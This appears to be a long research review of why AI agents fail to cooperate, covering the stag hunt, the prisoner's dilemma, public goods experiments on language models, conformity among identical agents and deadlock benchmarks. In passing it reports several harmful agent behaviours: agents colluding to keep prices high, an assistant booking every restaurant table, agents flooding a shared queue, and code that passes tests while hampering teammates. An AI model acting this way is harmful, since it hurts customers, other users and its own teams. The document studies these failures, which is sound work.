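# Why AI agents fail to cooperate in real deployments: differing incentives, partial observability and group size

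## The games and terms used to describe cooperation among AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions toward a goal someone has given it. Agents increasingly work alongside one another. For example, several may write parts of the same program, or one person's agent may arrange a meeting with another person's. How well each agent does depends partly on what the others do. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose, provides most of the terms for describing when agents cooperate and when they fail to. Researchers also test agents with its simplest games.

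### Agents and the people they act for

Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text to produce more of it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, reserves the word "agent" for systems that repeatedly plan how to make progress on a task, act through the available tools (such as a web browser or code editor), and observe the outcome. By this definition, the model alone is not an agent. It needs software that turns its text into actions and turns the results back into text. An agent gets most of its information about nearby agents through this software, so whoever designs the system also decides, sometimes unintentionally, how much each agent can see.

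A multi-agent system contains two or more agents that can affect each other's actions or knowledge. Two agents that edit the same calendar form such a system even if they never converse. Ten running copies of one model count as ten agents because each copy works from its own record of the task.

An agent's *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) adopt this term for AI in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. A company that splits a large job among several agents is a single principal, while a negotiation between a buyer's agent and a seller's agent has two. Reid and colleagues sort deployments along these lines. Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent and can change any of their instructions. Under federated governance, agents from several organisations interact under rules that all of them have accepted, as in an online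 marketplace. In an open environment, no central authority governs the agents.

Reid and colleagues consulted businesses including online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found that deliberate teamwork between agents was still rare in mid-2026. The main exception was coding, where a lead agent often hands parts of a job to worker agents. The finding covers only a selection of firms and will soon be out of date because the market changes by the month, but it helps explain why so much of the evidence about cooperation comes from games and simulations rather than records of working systems.

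Agents with the same owner can still have conflicting goals. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, list "mixed motive dynamics" among the failures to expect inside one organisation. Each agent pursues an objective that makes sense on its own, but the combined result is poor. This could easily happen with a purchasing agent that has a cost target and a logistics agent that has a speed target. Agents with separate owners may also have nearly the same goals. Hammond and colleagues give the example of two self-driving cars on one road, whose owners would both lose far more in a collision than either could gain from a risky overtaking manoeuvre.

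### Two ways for cooperation to fail

In game theory, a game specifies the players, the strategies available to each, and the payoff each receives from every combination of strategies. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. A game can have several equilibria, and an equilibrium can be bad for every player.

The stag hunt is a standard example of a *coordination game*, which has several stable outcomes and in which players do well only if their choices fit together. Two hunters each decide, without knowing the other's decision, whether to hunt a stag or a hare. Catching a stag takes both of them, but either can catch a hare alone. These payoffs, listed with the row player's first, come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997).

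| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If both hunt stag, a hunter who switches to hare drops from 4 to 3, so neither has a reason to switch. If both hunt hare, a hunter who switches alone drops from 3 to 0, so that outcome is also stable, even though both would prefer the stag. Which outcome they reach depends on what they expect of each other. If a hunter thinks the other will hunt stag with probability p, hunting stag is worth 4p on average and hunting hare is always worth 3, so stag is the better choice only when p exceeds three quarters. Two hunters who each think the chances are even will therefore both hunt hare and get 3 instead of 4, although neither would have gained by hunting hare while the other hunted stag.

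In a *social dilemma*, each player gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. The best-known case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and offers each a deal for confessing. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the accomplice, and confessing counts as defecting. The payoffs in this version come from *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a monograph on the links between game theory and machine learning.

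| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single prisoner's dilemma, defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does: 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator, and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, even though it gives each player 1 and mutual cooperation would give each 3. If the other player cooperates with probability p, defecting earns 1 + p more than cooperating, so the incentive to defect grows as a player becomes more confident that the other will cooperate. A believable promise to hunt stag solves the stag hunt, but a promise to cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma changes nothing unless breaking it brings a penalty.

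Tests of language models partly support this difference. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 written scenarios about AI risks, each structured as one of six two-player games. In one prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival state faces the same decision. On average, the models chose the action that was best for the two sides combined in 47% of the prisoner's dilemmas and 57% of the stag hunts. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 98% in the prisoner's dilemmas and 70% in the stag hunts, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 18% and 85%. Across all 15 models, the two scores are only weakly correlated, so a model that resists temptation may still lack confidence in its partner, or the reverse. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and a single choice in a written scenario is very different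 from a working deployment.

### What the players know

Writers on these games often run together three ideas about knowledge.

| Term | What each player knows | A game without it |
|---|---|---|
| Complete information | The rules and everyone's payoffs | A sealed-bid auction, where bidders do not know what the item is worth to the others |
| Perfect information | Every earlier move, at the moment of choosing | Poker, where nobody sees the other players' cards |
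| Perfect monitoring | After each round, exactly what every other player did | A shared budget, where members see the total spent but not who spent it |

Chess has both complete and perfect information. Poker has complete information, since everyone knows the rules and the stakes, but not perfect information. Simultaneous-move games, such as the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, are not strictly games of perfect information, because the players cannot know each other's move when they choose, even if they know everything else.

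Studies of AI agents nevertheless often use "perfect information" to mean that all payoffs and past moves are visible. The use of "complete information" has also broadened. The survey *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) first defines it as common knowledge of strategies and payoffs, and later applies it to systems whose agents also observe one another's actions.

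A typical test prompt, from *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), contains the rules of the game, a record of every earlier round, and a statement that the players act simultaneously. The accurate term for this is complete information with perfect monitoring. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) uses a similar phrase, "perfect monitoring of actions and common-knowledge stage payoffs". Even in that setting, agents don't know how heavily the others weigh future rounds against the present one.

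Monitoring matters because cooperation can be stable in a repeated game even when it isn't in a single round. Suppose two players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma both use grim trigger, cooperating until the other defects and then defecting in every later round. Each gets 3 a round by keeping to the rule. A player who breaks it gets 5 once and then 1 in each later round. Garrido-Merchán calculates that players do at least as well by keeping to the rule as long as they value the next round at least half as much as the current one, which is equivalent to at least an even chance of another round.

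This threat works only if players can see a defection. When everyone sees the same noisy signal instead of the moves themselves, players will sometimes punish a partner who did nothing wrong. When each player sees a different signal, they may not agree on whether anyone defected. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium of the repeated game, so even patient players who can see everything must work out which equilibrium the other expects, much like the hunters.

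### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify the failures of multi-agent systems by whether the agents share an objective and whether anyone wants them to cooperate. A failure to cooperate is *miscoordination* if the agents have the same objective, and *conflict* if their objectives differ but overlap. "Conflict" is broader here than in ordinary speech and covers any outcome that could be improved for one agent without making another worse off. *Collusion* is cooperation that ought not to happen, as when pricing agents keep prices high at the customers' expense.

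Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is clearly conflict in this sense. The stag hunt is harder to classify. Strictly, miscoordination requires agents with identical preferences over outcomes, but a hunter who catches a hare ranks the failed hunt higher than the partner who catches nothing. Hammond and colleagues accept that miscoordination also occurs where the common interest is large but incomplete. In this looser sense, it means a bad joint outcome among agents whose interests are compatible, which includes the failed stag hunt.

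Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about others. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because in those cases the agents' objectives diverge from the outcome people want, and more capable agents pursue their objectives more effectively. One of their examples is an assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest.

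The scores that Cobben and colleagues report only partly fit the prediction. In prisoner's dilemmas, Grok 4.1 Fast cooperated 2% of the time and the far smaller Llama 3.2 3B 77%, so greater capability does not by itself produce cooperation. In stag hunts, however, the small Qwen3 8B cooperated 85% of the time and GPT-5.2 only 31%, which is the opposite of what was predicted. The players in these scenarios could not communicate beforehand, though, and the optimism about miscoordination rests largely on communication.

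### How deployments differ from the small games

The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, as shown in the tables, each have two players in equal positions who know all the payoffs. Deployed systems differ from these games in the agents' incentives, what the agents can see, and how many agents there are.

Agents have *heterogeneous incentives* when their rewards or instructions point them toward different outcomes. Even agents with identically worded instructions can have opposed interests, as when two agents are each told to "get my user the last seat on the flight". Incentives can also differ by degree, which Hao and colleagues represent with a payoff that is a weighted mix of a private part and a part shared by the team. In the prisoner's dilemma table, for example, the shared part could be the two players' average payoff. Cooperating is then best whatever the other player does if the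 private part carries less than a fifth of the weight. If it carries more than three fifths, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Between those values, each player does best by doing the opposite of the other, so a moderate weight on the shared part changes the game without making cooperation safe.

*Partial observability* means that each agent sees only part of the state of the world, or of the other agents' actions or goals. Reid and colleagues give an invented example. A contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference. The chatbot passes an accurate request to a separate booking agent but doesn't mention where the contractor is travelling from. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. Both agents serve the same company, and neither has anything to gain from the mistake.

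*Group size* is the number of agents whose choices affect the result. It matters in social dilemmas with many players, such as the public goods game, in which players pay into a shared pot, and in coordination games such as the stag hunt. Suppose that catching a stag takes every member of the hunting party, and that each hunter independently has a 90% chance of turning up. In a party of two, the chance that the other hunter turns up is 90%, above the 75% needed to make the stag worth hunting. In a party of four, the chance that the other three all turn up is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, so each hunter does better to hunt a hare.

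## What a four-player game with everything visible can and cannot show

The *public goods game* extends the prisoner's dilemma to a group. Players contribute to a shared pot, and the experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among everyone, including those who contributed nothing. Economists have run the game with people for decades, and researchers now often use it to test cooperation among language models. In a standard version, four players each start a round with 20 tokens and choose how many to contribute, and the multiplier is 1.6. Each token contributed therefore returns 0.4 tokens to every player. This *marginal return* is the multiplier divided by the number of players.

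### Payoffs in one round and over many

A player's payoff for a round is:

payoff = 20 − own contribution + 0.4 × total contributions of all four players

A player who contributes a token gets back 0.4, a loss of 0.6, while the other three players gain 1.2 in total. This holds whatever the others do, so a player who cares only about tokens contributes nothing. The only Nash equilibrium of a single round is for nobody to contribute. The table shows the payoffs when each player contributes either all 20 tokens or none.

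| Number of contributors | Each contributor gets | Each of the others gets |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – |
| 3 | 24 | 44 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 |
| 0 | – | 20 |

Each player gets 32 if everyone contributes and 20 if nobody does. If one player withholds, that player gets 44 and the other three get 24 each, which is still more than if nobody had contributed. If a second player also withholds, the remaining two get 16 each, which is less than if nobody had contributed.

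As in the prisoner's dilemma, repetition can change this. Suppose all four players use grim trigger, here contributing everything until someone withholds and nothing from then on. Let δ be the chance, after each round, that there will be another. A player who keeps to the rule expects 32 tokens in every round, or 32/(1 − δ) in total. A player who withholds now expects 44 + 20δ/(1 − δ). Keeping to the rule is at least as good when δ ≥ 0.5. Withholding gains 12 tokens once and loses 12 in each later round, so the threat works if players can expect at least one more round on average. In larger groups the threshold can rise or fall, depending on how the marginal return changes.

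This calculation assumes that players don't know which round will be the last. If everyone knows that the game ends after round ten, the threat can't deter anyone in that round, so self-interested players will withhold. Withholding in round nine then has no later consequences, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Many experiments announce the number of rounds, and for those the theory predicts that nobody contributes. In practice, people usually start by contributing about half of their tokens and then gradually contribute less.

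### What language models contribute

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) ran this game for ten rounds on Qwen 2.5, a family of downloadable models. Teo tested six sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and varied settings such as the wording of the prompt and the randomness of the output. There were 360 combinations of size and settings, each with 24 groups of four agents. In the human data used for comparison, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, but the agents' average contribution rose at every model size, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round.

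The same thing happens in other model families. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran the same four-player game and got complete results for eleven downloadable models. In the first round, eight contributed close to the human average of half the tokens. By the tenth round, when people contribute about 15%, none was close. Seven models had increased their contributions, three had not changed theirs, and only Qwen3-32B had reduced its contribution, from 15% to nothing. In the same environment, a simple program that bases its contribution on what the others gave went from contributing 48% to 7%, so the human pattern is easy enough to reproduce. The models' match with people in round one is weak evidence of human-like play, since half is an obvious number to start with.

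Some models do stop cooperating. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave seven agents 20 tokens a round for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent first chose between two groups, only one of which let members spend tokens to reward or punish each other. The multiplier was again 1.6, so a contributed token returned about 0.23 to each player when all seven joined the same group. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, slightly more than people did in the experiment that inspired the design, and GPT-4o contributed 13.7. OpenAI's o1-mini, trained to reason at length before answering, averaged 5.4 and gave five tokens or fewer in 69% of its decisions. One of its explanations was that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff".

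Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe four patterns over time. Groups of the four conventional models built up high contributions and kept them there, while contributions in groups of o1-mini fell towards zero. Groups of o3-mini, another OpenAI model, kept contributing around ten tokens on its lower reasoning settings. Contributions from o1-preview and from o3-mini on its highest setting swung up and down, but the researchers could afford only one run of each, compared with five for the other models.

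The title of that paper attributes the result to reasoning, but o1-mini and Llama 3.3 70B differ in much else, including who made them and how. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison. It tested 41 downloadable models in six games, and some of these models can run with or without extended reasoning on the same weights. Reasoning made no clear difference to how close play came to the group's best outcome, but the margin of error was wide enough that a moderate effect in either direction is still possible. Newer models still mostly defect in one-shot dilemmas on CoopEval, a 2026 benchmark.

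*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) reduced the group to three players, each of whom could contribute either 10 tokens or nothing. Three copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o or Mistral Large played ten rounds with a multiplier of 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9. A player who contributes loses a net 6.3 tokens at the lowest multiplier but only 0.3 at the highest. Cooperation began at around 40–60%, was higher when the multiplier was higher, and declined over the rounds. The decline looks much more like human play than the flat lines from the four-player games do, but the prompt also told each agent to maximise its own payoff and gave it a "cooperative" or "selfish" personality. Agents with the selfish personality cooperated between zero and 2% of the time.

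### Effects of wording, language and units

Small changes to the prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. When Bin Tareaf swapped the order in which the prompt listed the two actions in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperation fell by 58 percentage points in Qwen3-14B and by 40 in Llama 3.1 8B. In the public goods game, presenting an agent's persona as a table instead of a sentence led Qwen2.5-7B to contribute an additional 21% of its tokens. But only 8 of 71 comparisons showed a clear effect when the agent received the same information in a different form, compared with 56 of 111 when the content changed, for example through a selfish persona or an instruction to reason step by step.

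Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, multiplied every payoff in a prisoner's dilemma by the same number. This should have no effect, because it is like quoting prices in cents instead of dollars. Yet across 10,000 games with five commercial models and multipliers from 0.01 to 1,000, cooperation shifted substantially, often in opposite directions for different models. When no payoff was above 1, all five models cooperated more after the instruction "You are selfish" than after "You are cooperative". At larger scales, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reversed this and followed their instructions.

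These opposite shifts can cancel out in an average. Kumar and colleagues found almost no average difference between two versions of their prompts across all their models, but some models may have moved up while others moved down.

Language also affects cooperation, although its effect is harder to determine. In the three-player game, Huynh and colleagues found more cooperation in English than in Vietnamese, with a gap of up to 29 percentage points among agents told to be cooperative, but Mistral Large behaved almost identically in both languages. Their prisoner's dilemma results are confusing. In the main text, they link Vietnamese to constant defection and English to more flexible play, but in the appendix they describe English as the most defecting language and Vietnamese as the most unconditionally cooperative. Translation can also change the task. The Arabic and Chinese prompts that Han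 and colleagues used describe the payoffs as penalties but ask the agent to maximise a reward. Han and colleagues therefore treat their five languages as five different prompts rather than five versions of the same one.

### Whether agents adapt to each other

Contributions can stay steady whether agents ignore each other or match each other. If four copies of a model start at ten tokens, the group average stays at ten both when each copy gives ten regardless of what the others do and when each copy matches the others. To tell these apart, a researcher has to change what the other players do.

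Teo did this by telling an agent how much the others had contributed on average and then asking for its own contribution. For each extra token from the others, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gave between 0.12 and 0.23 more, and the 32-billion-parameter model gave between 0.47 and 0.70 more, depending on the randomness setting. People who match others' contributions usually give 0.5 to 0.7 more. The largest model therefore responds to other players, and its contributions may have stayed flat partly because its partners, all copies of itself, gave it little reason to change.

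Teo instead sees the models as static players that recall a typical level of cooperation for the type of game and stay there. The tests of game length support this view. The 32-billion-parameter model contributed between 1.8 and 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it had a known one, as the theory suggests. But when the prompt said that a round was the last, the model kept contributing as before in all but one setting. It seems to have learned the general link between long games and cooperation without applying it to the round it was in.

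*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment with stronger models and scripted partners. Six players started with 40 units each and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the total reached 120, the players kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they lost all of it with a probability that the experimenters set. A player who contributes an equal share of the target, 20 units, has 20 left. A player who contributes nothing keeps 40 unless the loss occurs. The group as a whole therefore gains from reaching the target only when the risk of loss is above 50%.

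In groups of identical models, four of the five models tested (GPT-5.6 Luna, Qwen3-235B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) contributed about 20 units whether the risk was 10% or 100%. People did respond to risk in the original human experiment, where half of the groups reached the target at 90% risk and none did at 10%. When Huynh and colleagues set the risk to zero, so that contributing only wasted units, every model except GPT-5.6 Luna still contributed. Grok 4.20, the fifth model, gave nearly everything it had.

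One explanation is that the agents treated the target itself as their goal, because the prompt never gave them another. Huynh and colleagues tested this by telling the agents that only their own final cash mattered. At zero risk, Claude's average contribution dropped from 18.0 units to 0.3, and Gemini's from 19.9 to 1.4. Grok's fell only from 39.8 to 36.7. An experiment that leaves out the goal may therefore mostly measure what a model assumes it is supposed to do. Even with the goal stated, most models still did not adjust their contributions to the risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna went from contributing little at 10% risk (7.7 units) to a full share at 90% (20.1). When asked separately which strategy paid more, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly at each level of risk, but then contributed about the same amount.

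The agents' contributions depended more on their partners than on the risk. For every model except Grok, the type of scripted partner explained between 69% and 92% of the variation in contributions, while the risk explained at most 5%. Claude and Gemini almost always stopped contributing once the result was settled. Qwen3-235B and Grok kept contributing and wasted between 8 and 16 units a game, although some of this may be due to bad arithmetic, because the prompt didn't show the running total. None of the models reliably found the best reply. They played perfectly in only 186 of 1,000 games, and in all of those the best strategy was to contribute an equal share, which they tended to do by default.

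### The assumptions behind the game

The four-player game is simple because it holds constant many things that vary in real systems. The table lists seven of these simplifying assumptions, each with a deployment where it does not hold.

| Assumption | What it does in the game | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The players are fixed and known | Someone who withholds has to face the same three players in the next round | An agent in an online marketplace leaves after a bad deal and comes back under a new name |
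| Payoffs are equal | Full cooperation is worth 12 extra tokens to everyone | In a group food order, one user wants the lowest price and another wants the fastest delivery |
| Everyone knows the payoffs | Players can work out who would gain from withholding | The agents placing the group order don't know each other's spending limits |
| Actions are visible | Players know when to carry out their threat | Agents sharing a compute budget can't tell whether a large job was necessary or wasteful |
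| Players move in rounds | Nobody can act before the others have had a chance to choose | One agent changes a file in a code repository while another is still working from the old version |
| There are few possible actions | "Withholding" has a clear meaning | A coding agent submits code that passes every test but makes the next agent's work harder |
| The length is stated | Players can estimate how much future cooperation is worth | A shared compute job ends early because a person stops it |

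The result depends heavily on some of these assumptions. Suppose that one player gets back only 0.2 from each token in the pot, while the other three still get 0.4. If everyone contributes, this player ends up with 16 tokens, which is less than the 20 it would have if nobody contributed, so the others can't get it to contribute by threatening to stop. No number of future rounds would make that threat work, and if payoffs are private, the others may not know this.

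Some of the game's other assumptions matter less than they seem to. If players could see only the total in the pot, grim trigger would still work, because the punishment falls on everyone and nobody needs to know who withheld. A contribution lost by accident would be a problem, though, because it would lower the total just as cheating does. Dropping an assumption can even help cooperation. A known final round gives self-interested players a reason to stop cooperating, so an open-ended project may be a better setting than a ten-round game.

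### The case for small games

Economists have long questioned how far results from such games apply outside the laboratory. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), a study of what people consider appropriate when AI plays economic games for them, raises the same concern. But more realistic simulations contain many more design choices that could be responsible for a result. *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026), which studies simulated markets where buyer and seller agents negotiate, warns that the environment partly creates the behaviour that researchers later attribute to the agents.

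In a small game, a researcher can change one thing and leave everything else alone. The payoffs show that contributing at zero risk isn't sensible, and multiplying them all by ten can't give an agent a good strategic reason to cooperate more. In a working team of agents, there is rarely a known right answer to compare with. An agent that uses half the compute budget may be greedy or may have the hardest job.

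Small games are also quick to run. Kumar and colleagues ran all six of their games once in a median of 1.5 minutes, while a single run of their team task took 10.4 minutes. If behaviour in the games predicts how well a model works in a team, developers could use the games to screen models before building anything expensive.

### Whether game behaviour predicts team performance

Kumar and colleagues tested this idea directly. Their 41 models came from twelve families and had between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters. Copies of each model played in two groups of five, usually for five rounds, with 50 repetitions. The six games were:

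- **Weakest link:** players choose how much effort to make, and everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort.
- **Common resource:** players take tokens from a shared stock, and whatever remains triples and is shared out.
- **Common resource with punishment:** the same game, except that players can pay to punish members of their own group.
- **Collective risk:** players contribute towards a target and may lose their savings if the group misses it.
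- **Team production:** players draw on a shared pool to improve their work, and one very poor contribution ruins the team's output.
- **Public goods:** players divide ten tokens between themselves, a pot for their own group and a pot for everyone.

The same models then did a more realistic task, turning an artificial dataset into a scientific report on subjects such as changes in animal populations and faults in industrial sensors. Four teams of two or three agents handled data preparation, modelling, evaluation and writing, and shared one budget of between $0.50 and $10. A separate model scored each report from 0 to 1 for accuracy (whether it contained the right findings), quality (for example, whether it gave specific numbers and statistical tests) and completeness (whether it had all seven required sections). The analysis covers 3,473 combinations of model and conditions, and about 17,000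 runs.

The table shows the average change in each score when a model's behaviour in a game was one standard deviation higher, controlling for the model's size, its scores on three standard benchmarks and the task conditions.

| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| More effort in weakest link | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Taking more from the common resource | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 (unclear) |
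| Taking more when punishment is possible | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| Contributing more in collective risk | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
| Withdrawing more in team production | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Giving more to the group's pot in public goods | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |

Game behaviour is clearly related to team results, but the table doesn't show that more cooperative models generally make better teams. Models that gave more to their group in the public goods game wrote reports that scored higher for quality but lower for accuracy and completeness. The effects on accuracy are all small. The six games and the controls (model size, benchmark scores and task) together account for about 30% of the variation in accuracy, 53% in quality and 29% in completeness, so the games alone explain less.

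Withdrawal in the team production game is the only behaviour that goes with worse results on all three measures. Kumar and colleagues treat it as a sign of poor cooperation, but players have to withdraw tokens to do good work. If all ten withdraw 5, both teams fail and everyone loses 5, whereas if all ten withdraw 6, both teams succeed and everyone gains 14. A model that withdraws more than average may be greedy, or it may just be responding to the team's need for a certain level of effort.

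The 3,473 combinations are also not all independent data points, because a model's game scores are the same in every condition. The comparison is really between 41 models, many of them closely related. The regression has no separate term for other differences between models, which probably makes its margins of error too narrow. The two common resource games have very large and opposite effects on quality, which is another reason for caution. Models that take a lot in one version are likely to take a lot in the other, and it can be hard to separate the effects of overlapping measures in a regression.

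Even a strong correlation across models wouldn't show that cooperation causes good teamwork. Better training might make a model both play the games well and write better reports. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that the games have predictive value. They control for three benchmarks, which removes some of the problem, but no three benchmarks capture everything that makes a model capable.

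The task also keeps several of the game's assumptions. Every agent in a team came from the same model and worked towards the same report, so we can learn little from the results about agents that serve different people. Kumar and colleagues did vary what the agents could see. Hiding the remaining budget made no detectable difference to any of the three scores, but the agents shared a goal, so none could gain from the others' ignorance.

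The study's closest thing to a causal test was a prompt that asked agents to think about what others might be thinking. In the games, the prompt moved play a little closer to the best outcome for the group. In the science teams, it raised completeness by 0.02 and had no detectable effect on accuracy or quality.

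## Why agents with a shared goal still fail to coordinate

Agents that share a goal, like the science teams that Kumar and colleagues tested, still have to work out which of several equally good conventions to follow, who should do what, when to act, and whether a teammate will keep a promise. Teams fail at all of these even when nobody gains from the failure.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) is the best-known early list of such failures. Cemri, Pan and colleagues read records of agent teams at work and sorted the failures into 14 types. These fall into three groups: poor system design, such as having no rule for when to stop; misalignment between agents, such as ignoring a teammate's input; and inadequate checking of results (examples from *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown*, 2026). In an early version of the dataset, with more than 200 records, the three groups made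 up 42%, 37% and 21% of failures, according to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The dataset later grew to 1,642 records from seven frameworks.

The list describes systems in which a central program directs agents that share a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that three of the 14 types, including the loss of conversation history, do not arise when each agent keeps its own record. Cemri and colleagues predicted that better models would be "insufficient to address the full taxonomy" (quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent*, 2026). Newer models have since overcome some coordination problems but not others.

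### Matching choices and dividing roles

Suppose four agents start work at the same moment and cannot exchange messages. If they are copies of one model, they will probably all prefer the same option. This helps when they need to agree on one of four file formats, but hurts when they need to fill four different roles.

Even agents that choose at random rarely fill all the roles. The first agent can take any role, the second has a 3 in 4 chance of picking a free one, the third 2 in 4, and the fourth 1 in 4. Multiplying these gives 24/256, or about 9%. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, prove that agents cannot do better than this if they all choose independently and with the same probabilities. For N agents and K roles, the limit is:

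(1 − 1/K) × (1 − 2/K) × … × (1 − (N − 1)/K)

Any shared preference makes the agents less likely to fill all four roles. If they all favor the same role, each picking it with 70% probability and each of the others with 10%, the chance of filling all four falls to 1.7%. The chance that all four agents make the same choice rises from 1.6% to 24%, which would help if they had to agree on something, such as a file format. Agents that reason identically and always pick the same role never fill all four.

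The agents could try again after a clash, and if they chose at random they would succeed after about 11 attempts on average. But copies of one model may also react to the clash in the same way, like two people who keep stepping to the same side in a corridor. In *LoopBench* (2025), agents in a ring each try to pick a different colour from their neighbours. The test leaves out deterministic greedy rules because they provably fail when every position is identical.

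Yuan and colleagues observed this problem in a simple collecting task. Two copies of one model had ten steps to collect eight balls without exchanging messages. In one version, a ball counted only if exactly one agent picked it, and in the other only if both did. With no randomness in the model's output, the agents never completed the version that required different choices, even when one was labeled "Leader" and the other "Follower". The labels distinguished the agents but didn't assign balls to either one. Adding randomness sometimes led the agents to pick different balls, but it also did so when they needed to pick the same one.

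Asking each agent to predict its partner's choice had a similar drawback. It helped the agents pick different balls, but made them less reliable when they needed to pick the same one. The predictions were right more than 90% of the time when the agents needed to match, which they could do without predicting, but only about 30% of the time when they needed to differ. A better prompt gave every agent the same rule for using its label, which was to work out a division of labour for the whole team and then take the part that went with the label. Across all versions of the task, this raised the success rate from 71.1% with prediction to 99.6%.

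Newer models may find such rules on their own. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told each of 13 models that the other player was the same model, then had two copies play a single round without messages. The score was 1 for the best joint result, 0 for the worst equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy, and −1 for the worst joint result. Several small downloadable models, including Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 2 9B, scored above 0 when the copies had to make matching choices and below −0.5 when they had to make different ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did far better at choosing differently. These two models may have used their positions in the payoff table, where one copy is player 1 and the other is player 2, but Sinishaw and colleagues did not test this. They also did not test the two models in larger teams, because of the cost.

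### Conformity in larger groups

Large groups of identical agents can make the same choice even when they have many options. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an early experiment in which 30 agents came online at the same time to build a game. Eighteen of them created a branch (a separate line of changes to the code) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop, several agents titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject.

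Being able to communicate didn't always help agents coordinate. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, over half built either ray tracers, which draw images by simulating light, or compilers that can compile themselves. The agents could have messaged each other to choose different projects or share lessons, but those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

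In another experiment, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. The failure was partly a social dilemma, because each agent was trying to get its own jobs through and not just pursuing a shared goal. Conformity made the problem worse, because all the agents adopted the same tactic.

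Anthropic does not say which Claude models chose the identical branch names or flooded the queue. It expects agents in real deployments to vary more, since they will have different histories and won't all be Claude. There are also signs of progress. In later game-building swarms, Sonnet 5 agents could work on shared files and still merge most of their changes, while Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents often abandoned theirs.

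### Timing and shared resources

Agents that need the same resources can block each other. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests this with the dining philosophers, a classic computer science puzzle. Five agents sit in a circle with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each agent needs the forks on both sides to eat. At each step, an agent can grab the left fork, grab the right fork, put down what it holds, or wait. If all five grab the left fork at once, they reach a *deadlock*, in which nobody can eat until someone puts one down.

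The table shows how often groups of five deadlocked without messages. A group that ran out of time before everyone had eaten enough also counted as deadlocked.

| Model | Deadlock, all acting at once | Deadlock, taking turns | Meals per step, all acting at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% | 0.46 |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% | 0.44 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% | 0.27 |
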